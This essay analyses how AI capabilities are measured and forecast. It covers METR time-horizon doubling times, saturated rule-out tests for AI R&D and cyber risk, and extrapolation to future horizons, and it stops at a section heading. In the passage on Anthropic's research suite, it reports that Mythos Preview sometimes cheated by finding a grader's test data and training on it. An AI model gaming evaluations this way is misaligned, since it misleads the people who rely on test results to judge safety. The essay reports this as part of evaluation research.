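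Zero Energy is an extreme case of a narrow test, since success means compromising one network. Its published completion rates are 0%, 100% and 100%, so a forecaster learns that the threshold lies between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra but not how far apart those models are. FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and hardware, has four grades of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results for the same two models:

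| FrontierCyber grade | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model was clearly better on this test but still far from the ceiling, so the next few models will have room to improve. The grades are an imperfect guide to difficulty, though. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, which suggests either that the designers misjudged what is hard for models or that each grade has too few challenges for a precise score. A test has a useful spread only if its tasks differ in difficulty for models, and designers can't be sure they do until models start to pass some of them.

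### When a threshold test saturates

Developers also use capability tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Many of these are rule-out tests, in which the developer picks tasks that any model with a particular dangerous ability should be able to do, and treats failure as evidence that the model lacks that ability.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 95% of the time, and one without it would pass 10% of the time. If the new model fails, the assessor's estimate falls to about 1.4% by Bayes' rule. A year later, models have improved enough that those without the ability pass 90% of the time. If the assessor again starts from 20% and the next model passes, the estimate rises only to 21%. Because models now usually pass with or without the ability, the test can no longer provide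 much reassurance, and a pass is only very weak evidence of danger.

Anthropic reached this point with its tests of AI research and development. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which it reported its tests of the model in April 2026, the company wrote that Mythos Preview and the models immediately before it exceeded top human performance thresholds on every task in its automated research suite. The suite therefore no longer provided evidence that the models fell short of the abilities in question. Anthropic continued to publish the tasks with open-ended scores so that readers could compare models. These are five of them, with thresholds that Anthropic expresses as hours of human work:

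| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level processor code | 252× | 190× | 399× | 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecast a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | below 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speed up the training of a language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | above 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | above 12 = 4 hours |
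| Write a compiler (complex tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% = 40 hours |

Most scores in this suite still distinguish between the models, although Anthropic calls the suite saturated. For example, Mythos Preview's speed-up in training a language model was about three times that of Opus 4.5. Both speed-ups were far beyond the threshold, so the difference was irrelevant to the safety decision. A suite can therefore remain useful for ranking models when it can no longer rule out an ability.

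The first row also shows that a model's failure can depend on its scaffold. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.6 fell just short of the eight-hour threshold, but with an experimental one it reached 427×, well above the 40-hour threshold. A failed test is therefore evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the testers have tried hard to get its best performance. High scores need checking too, because Mythos Preview sometimes cheated in two of these tasks in ways that Anthropic hadn't seen before in these tests, once by finding the grader's test data and training its forecasting model on it. Anthropic excluded the attempts that involved cheating.

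Anthropic had to determine whether Mythos Preview could speed up AI progress enough to fit two years' worth into one. In April 2026 it concluded that the model could not, mainly because Anthropic had used the model extensively in its own work and found that it did not seem close to replacing research staff. Of 18 staff members who answered a survey, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the model's scaffold.

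Anthropic also introduced a rule-out test that doesn't depend on any single suite. It combined hundreds of benchmarks into one capability index and checked whether its models' scores were rising faster than before. No acceleration would have meant that AI was not accelerating progress. But the recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the period, so this test also failed to rule out the danger. Anthropic then argued, based on interviews with the people involved, that human researchers were responsible for the gains it could identify. It acknowledged that it could not publish much of the supporting detail. The index also had a ceiling problem, because most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain.

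Staff surveys are a weak substitute for an unsaturated test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey with 16 respondents. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes the key question, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1%. Anthropic asked the five people who initially chose a higher answer to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up with those who chose "unlikely". METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its conclusion largely on outside evidence, including its own evaluations and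 the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated research in any dangerous field.

A similar change has taken place in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that preliminary results were too strong to rule out this level, which is a weaker claim than saying the model had reached it. AISI's later results on Zero Energy are positive evidence, and AISI said they support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. They are much stronger evidence than a pass on an easy test, because an older model had failed on the same network. But they come from one simulated company with no defenders, so they can't establish how often the models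 would succeed against real companies whose staff respond to an attack.

The same gap between simulation and reality affects tests of other dangers. Anthropic tested whether a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that does not refuse harmful requests could run an influence campaign by itself. The model scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic cautioned that the test appeared saturated and measured performance only in simulation.

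## Doubling times: why the trend is better known than any one point

METR is fairly confident that the horizons of the best models have doubled every five to eight months since 2019, even though it can't say whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 6 hours or 60. Both estimates rest on the same kind of data, but the trend is more certain because horizons have grown several thousandfold over that period, and an error of a factor of two is small by comparison.

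### Fitting the line

The success curves give each model a horizon. For the second stage of the analysis, METR keeps the models that set a record when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + bx

Here x is the release date in years and b is the number of doublings per year, so the doubling time is 365/b days. For the models in the March 2025 paper, b is about 1.76, which gives the 207 days reported there. Kwa and colleagues fit the line by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances between the points and the line. This method gives every model equal weight, however wide its interval. They found that giving the more precise points extra weight made little difference.

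A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic curves, but these fitted poorly, whereas the exponential curve explained at least 96% of the variation. They didn't fit more elaborate curves because a dozen points are too few to estimate extra parameters reliably.

Keeping only record-setters makes the points somewhat too high on average, because a model whose measured horizon is too high by luck is more likely to count as a record. If the exaggeration is the same throughout, it raises the line without changing the doubling time. But it is probably larger for the newest models, whose errors are larger, and that would make recent growth look slightly too fast.

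### Why a long record narrows the range

Suppose two models come out a year apart, and the second model's true horizon is eight times the first's, which is three doublings. METR measures each horizon to within one doubling in either direction. If the errors are independent, the error in the difference is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 doublings. METR could therefore find anything from 1.6 to 4.4 doublings in that year, which means a doubling time between 2.7 and 7.6 months.

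If the two models were instead six years and ten doublings apart, with the same errors, METR would find between 8.6 and 11.4 doublings, and a doubling time between 6.3 and 8.4 months. Each horizon would be as uncertain as before, but the error of 1.4 doublings would be a small part of the total.

For n models spread evenly over T years, each with a standard error of s doublings, the standard error of the growth rate is roughly

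SE(b) ≈ (s/T)√(12/n)

Doubling the number of models narrows the interval by a factor of 1.4, while doubling the period they cover halves it. With twelve models, s = 0.5 and a true rate of 1.8 doublings a year, six years of data give an interval of 186 to 223 days for the doubling time, and two years give 159 to 279 days.

The published interval, 166 to 240 days, is wider than the formula gives for six years, partly because the errors aren't independent. Shared errors can also make an estimate more precise, as they do when two models are compared, and Kwa and colleagues give this as a reason to trust the trend more than any single point. If the errors of the two models released a year apart had a correlation of 0.6, the interval for their doubling time would be 3.1 to 5.7 months instead of 2.7 to 7.6.

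But models share errors mainly with others of similar ability. GPT-2's horizon depends almost entirely on the SWAA questions, while o3's depends on tasks that take people from minutes to many hours. If METR happened to choose easy hour-long tasks, the horizons of all the 2025 models would rise together while GPT-2's stayed the same, making the trend line steeper. Shared errors therefore cancel out less in the trend since 2019 than in a comparison of two recent models.

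### Errors that cancel and errors that bend the line

An error that doubles every human time moves the whole trend line up by one doubling but doesn't change its doubling time. Similarly, the 80% horizons in the March 2025 paper were much shorter than the 50% horizons, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizons. Task mix can also affect the level without much affecting the pace. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for "messiness", which covers features of real work such as unclear feedback or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks, but between January 2023 and May 2025 their success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both messy and clean tasks.

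Forecasts are also less sensitive to an error that changes every horizon by the same factor than to an error in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would arrive about 4.8 years after o1. It would arrive 0.6 years later than that if all horizons were really half as long, but 4.8 years later if the doubling time were really twice as long.

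Thomas Kwa defends the study mainly on this point. In METR's note on the method's limits, he writes that the long-run pace and the date it implied for a one-month horizon mattered more than any single model's horizon. He says it makes little difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A rough calculation with the models' release dates supports him, since moving GPT-2 across that range changes the doubling time by about a month, from around 185 days to around 215.

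An error that grows with task length is more serious because it changes the estimated doubling time. Suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks but become increasingly too long, reaching double the true value for the longest. Kwa replies that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. The error would add one more doubling, making the estimated doubling time only about 7% too short.

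The same error matters much more over a shorter range. If it built up between one-hour and five-hour tasks, METR would find 3.3 doublings instead of the true 2.3, and its estimate of the doubling time would be 30% too short. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, raised this concern about growth in 2025. Most of the long tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in the estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much growth sped up that year.

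Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart and have horizons of 60 and 320 minutes on TH1.1, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 months. If the times that determine Opus 4.5's horizon were 50% too long, its true horizon would be 213 minutes and the doubling time 4.9 months. If they were a third too short, the horizon would be 480 minutes and the doubling time three months. Cunningham's objection therefore barely affects the trend since 2019, but it fully applies to claims about a single recent year.

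Kwa and colleagues found a clear case of this error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. Its designers had sorted the repairs by how long they should take an engineer who already knew the code. Kwa and colleagues converted the shortest category, under 15 minutes, to 3.9 minutes. When METR's contractors tried four of these tasks, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33. Two tasks in the one-to-four-hour category took about as long as expected. The easy tasks were therefore recorded as roughly eight times too short for a newcomer, and the horizons of the weaker models came out far too low:

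| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench Verified. The trend had a doubling time of 143 days on METR's tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Seven timed attempts on six tasks are too few to measure the error well, but the estimated error matches the size of the gap for Claude 3 Opus.

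Errors that mainly affect the newest models also change the slope of the trend, as the mistake in METR's fitting software did until March 2026. Noise in the human times has a similar effect. Barry's correction for it, in METR's note on modelling assumptions, would shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% but barely change Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The doubling time measured between those two models would lengthen from about 97 days to 118. The trend over the longer record is steadier, and the doubling times in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed by less than 10% in every variation.

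### How new tasks changed the pace

When METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1 in January 2026, it published doubling times for both suites and for three periods. The last column shows the equivalent growth per year.

| Models included | TH1 doubling time (95% interval) | TH1.1 doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year, TH1 → TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, partly from TH1 | 3.6× → 3.6× |
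| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 4.6× → 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10× → 17× |

The 196-day figure differs from the paper's 207 days because it includes later models. METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the TH1.1 trend since 2019 uses their old horizons. This probably matters little, because most of the information about those three models comes from the SWAA questions, and METR kept all of those questions.

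METR's January update lowered its estimate of the doubling time between 2023 and 2025 from 165 days to 131. The change came from how METR measured progress over that period, mostly from the new tasks and to a lesser extent from the smaller set of models and the new software. The update therefore revised the estimate of how fast AI had been improving all along, and did not show that AI had just sped up.

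The revision came from both ends of the period, as the GPT-4 estimates fell and those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5, 21 months apart, TH1 gives four doublings and TH1.1 gives nearly six. The doubling time for the same two models therefore falls from 5.2 months to 3.6.

The original GPT-4 strongly affects any claim of acceleration because it came out between the slow early period and the fast recent one. A lower horizon for GPT-4 makes earlier growth look slower and later growth look faster. On TH1, the horizon doubled every 203 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and every 172 days from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. With the TH1.1 figures for the later two models, those become 222 and 151 days, and the apparent speed-up grows from 18% to 47%.

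GPT-4's horizon is also unusually hard to measure, because it lies in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty. This may be why a modest change in the tasks cut the GPT-4 estimates so sharply. The trend since 2023 starts with models in the same range.

According to METR, the TH1.1 doubling time since 2023 lies inside the TH1 interval. This is only weak evidence of agreement, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and the two suites share 155. The two estimates are 2.2 and 2.8 doublings per year, each with a standard error of just under 0.3. For suites with no tasks in common, the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors, which is unremarkable. With so many shared tasks, it is more like two or three, so chance alone is a poor explanation. This supports METR's view that the new tasks differ somewhat in difficulty.

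Doubling times are safer to compare only within one suite. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (110 days), but it came from a new suite, TH2, so the difference from 131 days doesn't by itself show that growth sped up.

### Whether growth has sped up

Within each suite, the doubling time is shorter for more recent periods. On TH1 it falls from 196 days to 165 and then 109. But these three estimates use overlapping sets of models, and the ones for shorter periods are less reliable.

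Doubling times estimated from a single year of models are unreliable. For 2024, the highest of three estimates is about twice the lowest. In early work with only the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about three months for models released that year. They later added a third task collection and reported 143 days. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 185 days for 2024, compared with 135 for 2025 up to August and 210 historically.

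The choice of starting date explains part of this. On TH1, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes, and GPT-4o, released the following May, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes. By December 2024, o1 had reached 39 minutes. A trend fitted from early 2024 leaves out most of the slow period, so it is steeper than one fitted from March 2023. An analyst who looks at the plot and then starts the trend where growth speeds up will overstate the acceleration.

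Kwa and colleagues were cautious for these reasons. They found that o3 lay above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), but they had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025. They recommended a change-point analysis, which tests whether the growth rate changed at some point and accounts for the analyst having chosen that point from the data.

Later models have strengthened the case that growth has sped up. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether organizations will use coding agents to build software they now buy, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) fitted a trend to frontier models released before February 2025 and compared it with later ones. All eight later models had longer horizons than the trend predicted, typically 3.6 times as long. These eight results aren't independent, because METR measured all the models on the same few long tasks. But even if the human times used for those tasks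 were twice the true values, the typical model's horizon would still be 1.8 times as long as the trend predicted. Growth since 2024 has very probably been faster than before, although the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

The shape of the growth is harder to establish. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four kinds of trend to the TH1.1 data and found that they described the past about equally well, so the horizons alone can't show whether growth changed pace once, is still getting faster or has been steady with some scatter.

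Measuring AI progress in a different way helps to separate a change in AI from a change in tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence is a capability index that combines many benchmarks, so the result doesn't depend on METR's mix of long tasks. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The finding concerns a speed-up after October 2025, so it doesn't show whether there was an earlier one in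 2024.

### What a ceiling does to the line

Claims that the trend is accelerating depend most on the newest models, which TH1.1 measures worst. METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. An analyst can take such results at face value, drop them or treat them as lower bounds, and the estimate of the recent doubling time depends on that choice.

Suppose the best models, released four months apart, have true horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. If the analyst enters the last two as 16 hours, the highest value the suite can measure, the estimated doubling time is 5.6 months instead of 4. Growth seems to slow only because the suite has no harder tasks.

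Dropping the last two models gives the right doubling time if the other horizons are exact. When the horizons have errors, dropping models biases the result, because the analyst has to choose which ones to drop based on their measured horizons. A model with a true horizon of 16 hours is kept only if its estimate is too low. With errors of up to a factor of two, the estimates that are kept average about 12 hours. Using 12 hours instead of 16 in the example lengthens the doubling time from 4 months to about 4.4.

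The third way is a censored regression. A measured model contributes to the likelihood according to its distance from the line, as usual. A model known only to exceed a limit L contributes the probability that it would do so:

P(h > L) = Φ((a + bx − log₂ L)/s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the typical scatter around the line, in doublings. The model hardly affects the fit if the line passes well above L at that date, because this probability is then close to 1, but it pulls the fit up if the line passes below L, where the probability is small. Using this probability in the fit removes the bias caused by dropping models, and in the example the doubling time returns to about four months.

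A lower bound can show that growth hasn't stalled, but not that it has sped up. If the last two models in the example had horizons of 64 and 1,000 hours, all three methods would give the same results as before.

Malo and colleagues follow METR's rule of leaving out models with time horizons above 16 hours, and report a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with a 95% interval from 102 to 154. The rule excludes Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, which has the longest horizon in the series at 17.4 hours. Growth at the reported pace from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have reached about 16.7 hours by then, so the excluded estimate looks like a continuation of the trend. But its interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, or from one doubling below the expected value to 1.7 doublings above it, so it is compatible with a slowdown, steady growth or a sharp acceleration.

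### A forecast band that leaves out the tasks

Malo and colleagues extend their line until it reaches a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month, in September 2027. Their band around that date, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, runs from April 2027 to February 2028. They computed it by drawing 10,000 new sets of models with replacement and refitting the line to each.

All of those sets use the same measured horizons, and therefore the same tasks. The band shows how much the date depends on which models are in the series. As they acknowledge, it leaves out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks, which METR considers the main source of error in a horizon. If the TH1.1 tasks make every model since 2023 look twice as capable as another reasonable suite would, then using that other suite would lower the line by one doubling and make the date 129 days later, most of the way to the end of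 the band. An error confined to the newest models would also tilt the line, which could move the date further.

The band also doesn't include uncertainty about which starting year to use. When Malo and colleagues fit the line to models since 2019 instead of 2023, it reaches 167 hours in November 2028, nine months after the latest date in their band for the recent trend.

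## Extrapolating the trend: the argument premise by premise

A forecaster who extends METR's trend line to date some future event, such as AI that can do a year of a researcher's work, relies on four premises:

1. METR has measured the past trend accurately enough to extend it.
2. The horizon will keep growing along a curve of the same shape.
3. On tasks longer than any METR has tried, human time will keep the relation to AI difficulty that it has on shorter ones.
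4. The event will happen when the horizon reaches a particular length.

The forecast depends on all four premises, but some mistakes in them move the date by a few months and others by many years.

### How far an error moves the date

If the best models have a horizon of h hours and it doubles every D months, the wait until it reaches H hours is

months = D × log₂(H/h)

If today's horizon is wrong by a factor of k, the wait changes by D × log₂ k months, where D is the doubling time in months, no matter how distant the target is. ErnestScribbler's extreme case for a systematic error in the human times was a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. That moves the date by about 4 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and by about 8 months if it is 7.

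An error in the doubling time affects the forecast more when the target is further away, because it applies to every doubling on the way. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new task suite, and the table starts from that figure.

| Target horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
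| 40 hours (a working week) | 0.6 | 2 months | 4 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months |

The horizon would reach a working year around October 2028 at the faster pace and July 2030 at the slower one. A 2.3-fold error in today's horizon matters more than the choice of pace for a target of 40 hours, but less for targets beyond about 65 hours. A forecast of a distant date therefore depends less on the exact level of today's horizon than on how fast it is growing and whether that growth will last.

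### Whether METR has measured the trend well enough

The best support for the measured trend is that it hardly changes when analysts vary the method. ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, which at the recent pace would shift the projected date of a one-working-year horizon by about two months. Kwa and colleagues similarly argued in 2025 that even if their horizons were off by a factor of 10, it would take less than a decade for AI agents to be doing much of the software work that takes people days or weeks. A factor of 10 is 3.3 doublings, or 23 months at seven months each.

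Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects this defense because it works only if every human time is wrong by about the same factor. METR recruited people largely through its staff's professional network, and many worked outside their specialty. Witkin suspects that specialists would finish the long tasks much sooner but could save little time on the shortest ones. If so, the true range of task lengths would be narrower than METR's, and the true doubling time would be longer.

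How much longer depends on the size of the error. Suppose METR's times are right for its shortest tasks and 18 times too long for its longest, which is the biggest gap METR found between its contractors' times and those of the maintainers of its own code. The measured range then shrinks from 13.3 doublings to 9.1, and the long-run doubling time rises from 207 days to about 300. If the new suite has the same fault, today's horizon is 1.5 hours instead of 27, and a horizon of 2,000 hours would be eight and a half years away, compared with three and a half at the slower pace in the table.

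But the evidence doesn't show that the error grows with task length in this way. METR's comparison found a large gap even on a five-minute repair, so short jobs have inflated times too. Witkin also cites METR's review of 50 recordings, in which people spent 25% to 75% of their time on short tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. At 75%, a short task looks four times as long as the work in it. Inflated times on short tasks make the weak early models look better than they were, which hides some of the growth. ErnestScribbler worries that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. This is untested, but if true, it would also mean that growth was faster than METR reports.

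Witkin makes two further criticisms of the data:

- METR paid people by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most of them had little reason to hurry. This probably did lengthen the times. METR itself says that its figures likely overestimate how long an expert needs. It would bend the trend only if people dawdled more on some lengths of task than on others.
- Of 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could identify in the first suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks, so models may have seen them in training. This would bend the trend if newer models had memorized more than older ones. The largest effect METR found when it left out public tasks was the 40% drop for Claude Opus 4.6. That is 0.7 doublings, or less than three months at the recent pace.

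Witkin is right that METR's published intervals leave out errors in the human task times, and expected that including them would make the intervals enormous. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that it doesn't if the errors are independent. The long-run trend is accurate enough to extend, with an error of perhaps tens of percent in the doubling time. That error is smaller than the gap between the long-run pace and the recent one, and the data don't show which pace will continue.

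### Whether the curve will keep its shape

METR extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale because exponential growth fitted the record best. It does not use an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. These are good reasons to describe past growth as exponential, but they give weaker support for expecting exponential growth in 2029.

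Moss tested the alternatives in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. His Bayesian analysis starts with a prior range for every unknown quantity and narrows it using the results on TH1.1. It relates each AI model's ability to its release date using one of four curves. The first is a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon because ability corresponds to the logarithm of human time. The others are a quadratic curve that bends upward, a power law that can bend either way, and a saturating curve that levels off.

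All four curves predicted left-out results about equally well, but their dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month differ widely, as do their dates for 125 years. Each range is a 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true date if the curve and the priors are right.

| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
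| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The dates from the three rising curves differ by ten months for the nearer target and by two and a half years for the farther one. The saturating curve fits the past data equally well but almost never reaches either target. Moss's dates look late compared with September 2027, the date Malo and colleagues gave for 167 hours, partly because Moss appears to use a calendar month of about 730 hours. The intervals are also too narrow, as Moss says, because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

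In a reply to the post, Thomas Kwa pointed out that METR has data back to 2019 and that most of these curves would probably fit the early years badly. Kwa guessed that the straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole record best. When Moss added the older results, the fits were again about equal, but a visible kink in the data was hard for any smooth curve to fit. A longer record may eventually rule out some shapes, but so far it hasn't.

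The same uncertainty dominates a better-known forecast, the timelines model from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. The model has a parameter for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. In METR's note on the limits of time horizons, Kwa reports that changing this parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder, an AI able to take over an AI company's programming, anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

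A simplified version shows why. If the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

months = D(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

With D at 3.6 months and a starting horizon of 27 hours, the waits are:

| d | 167 hours | 2,000 hours | 20,000 hours | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 months | 17 months | 23 months | 36 months |
| 1 | 9 months | 22 months | 34 months | never |
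| 1.1 | 10 months | 29 months | 53 months | never |

The value of d hardly affects when the horizon reaches a working month, but it changes the wait for ten working years by more than a factor of two. If d is below 1, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The past record doesn't determine d. If the doubling time shortened steadily from seven months to 3.6 over ten doublings, d is about 0.94 and the horizon becomes infinite in about five years. If growth changed pace once, perhaps because of a new training method, and has been steady since, d is 1 and the horizon never becomes infinite.

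Those who expect d to be below 1 usually argue that an AI able to do every task people can do, of any length, would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some stage. Kwa calls this a good argument. But an infinite horizon requires a success rate that stops falling as tasks get longer. A model with even a tiny constant chance of an unrecoverable mistake in each hour has a finite horizon, as in Ord's half-life formula, and people fail at long projects too. The argument also doesn't establish when growth would become faster than exponential.

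Greenblatt thought in 2025 that the bend would matter eventually, but gave only a 10–15% chance that it would double the average pace before models reach an 80% horizon of one month. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance at about 35%. Greenblatt's estimate was low because the data showed little sign of the bend, and because people seem to need new skills as projects lengthen to a few months, after which the same skills are enough for projects of years. AI systems would probably reach that point later than people do.

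*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the TH1.1 results, put recent growth at about tenfold a year but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By then, it argued, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would take up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow faster than the budgets themselves. Tenfold growth a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. The slowdown had therefore not shown up by then, although the tasks were different and the prediction extends through 2027.

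Most of the evidence for a speed-up now comes from outside the plot. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration it had found at Anthropic. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has made the pace 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this extrapolation naive.

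The argument depends on whether the speedup compounds, with faster research producing models that speed research up further. If the pace doubles once and stays there, the trend line gets steeper but remains straight. Horizons measured up to November can't distinguish the two cases, because the curves had barely separated by then.

### Whether longer tasks stay on the same scale

How long METR's software tasks take humans is a good guide to how hard they are for AI, over a range from a few seconds to 30 hours. The main exception is between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty for AI changes little as the human time increases. Because the relation holds over such a wide range, it could well hold for tasks up to ten times longer.

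Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason in principle why difficulty should rise by the same amount with each doubling of task length. It may stay flat over some range of longer tasks or climb steeply, and a statistical model that assumes a straight line would not reveal either. Suppose difficulty hardly rises between 30 and 300 hours. Once AI could do 30-hour tasks, it would soon do 300-hour ones, skipping most of the time forecast for those 3.3 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would be able to do tasks that take a working year about a year earlier than forecast. If difficulty instead climbed twice as fast over that range, AI would reach that point about a year later than forecast.

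The relation between human time and AI success has already failed to hold elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply time horizons to video understanding, where the two had a low correlation, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found similar results across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Within software, Kwa notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a task's monetary value and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer. Price should be a decent proxy for an engineer's hours, and Kwa still doesn't know why it wasn't.

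Cotra points out that long projects are also easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share the job of debugging one failing test, but they can share a month of work on a website, with one person building the checkout and another the inventory panel. If most long projects are made up of shorter ones, a team of AI agents that can each do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Difficulty would then barely increase with project length beyond 80 hours.

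Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and a list of tickets can't fully convey that understanding. Dividing a six-month project (about 1,000 hours) into tasks that workers could do without it might itself take two months (about 330 hours). Even then, an AI would need a time horizon of about 330 hours instead of 1,000, which is 1.6 fewer doublings.

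Collaboration may have the opposite effect. All the tasks in METR's older suites are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the AI can do a three-year project with as much feedback from a manager as a person gets, or with none. He concludes that there is no right answer, because those suites contain no tasks with back-and-forth between agent and person.

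METR also doesn't count work as one long task if it splits easily into parts. If nearly every year-long project splits this way, few year-long tasks exist, and a 2,000-hour horizon describes a rare kind of work. Cotra's best example of a long task that doesn't split is a mathematician struggling with one conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would remove the part of a project's length that comes only from its size.

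How precisely a task is specified also affects the time horizon. In March 2026 Cotra judged that agents already had horizons above 100 hours on extremely well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler, when Opus 4.6 had just scored 12 hours on METR's suite. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* goes further and predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Going from 12 hours to 100 takes about three doublings, so the choice of long tasks can move a forecast by most of a year, even without measurement error.

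### Whether a horizon corresponds to the outcome

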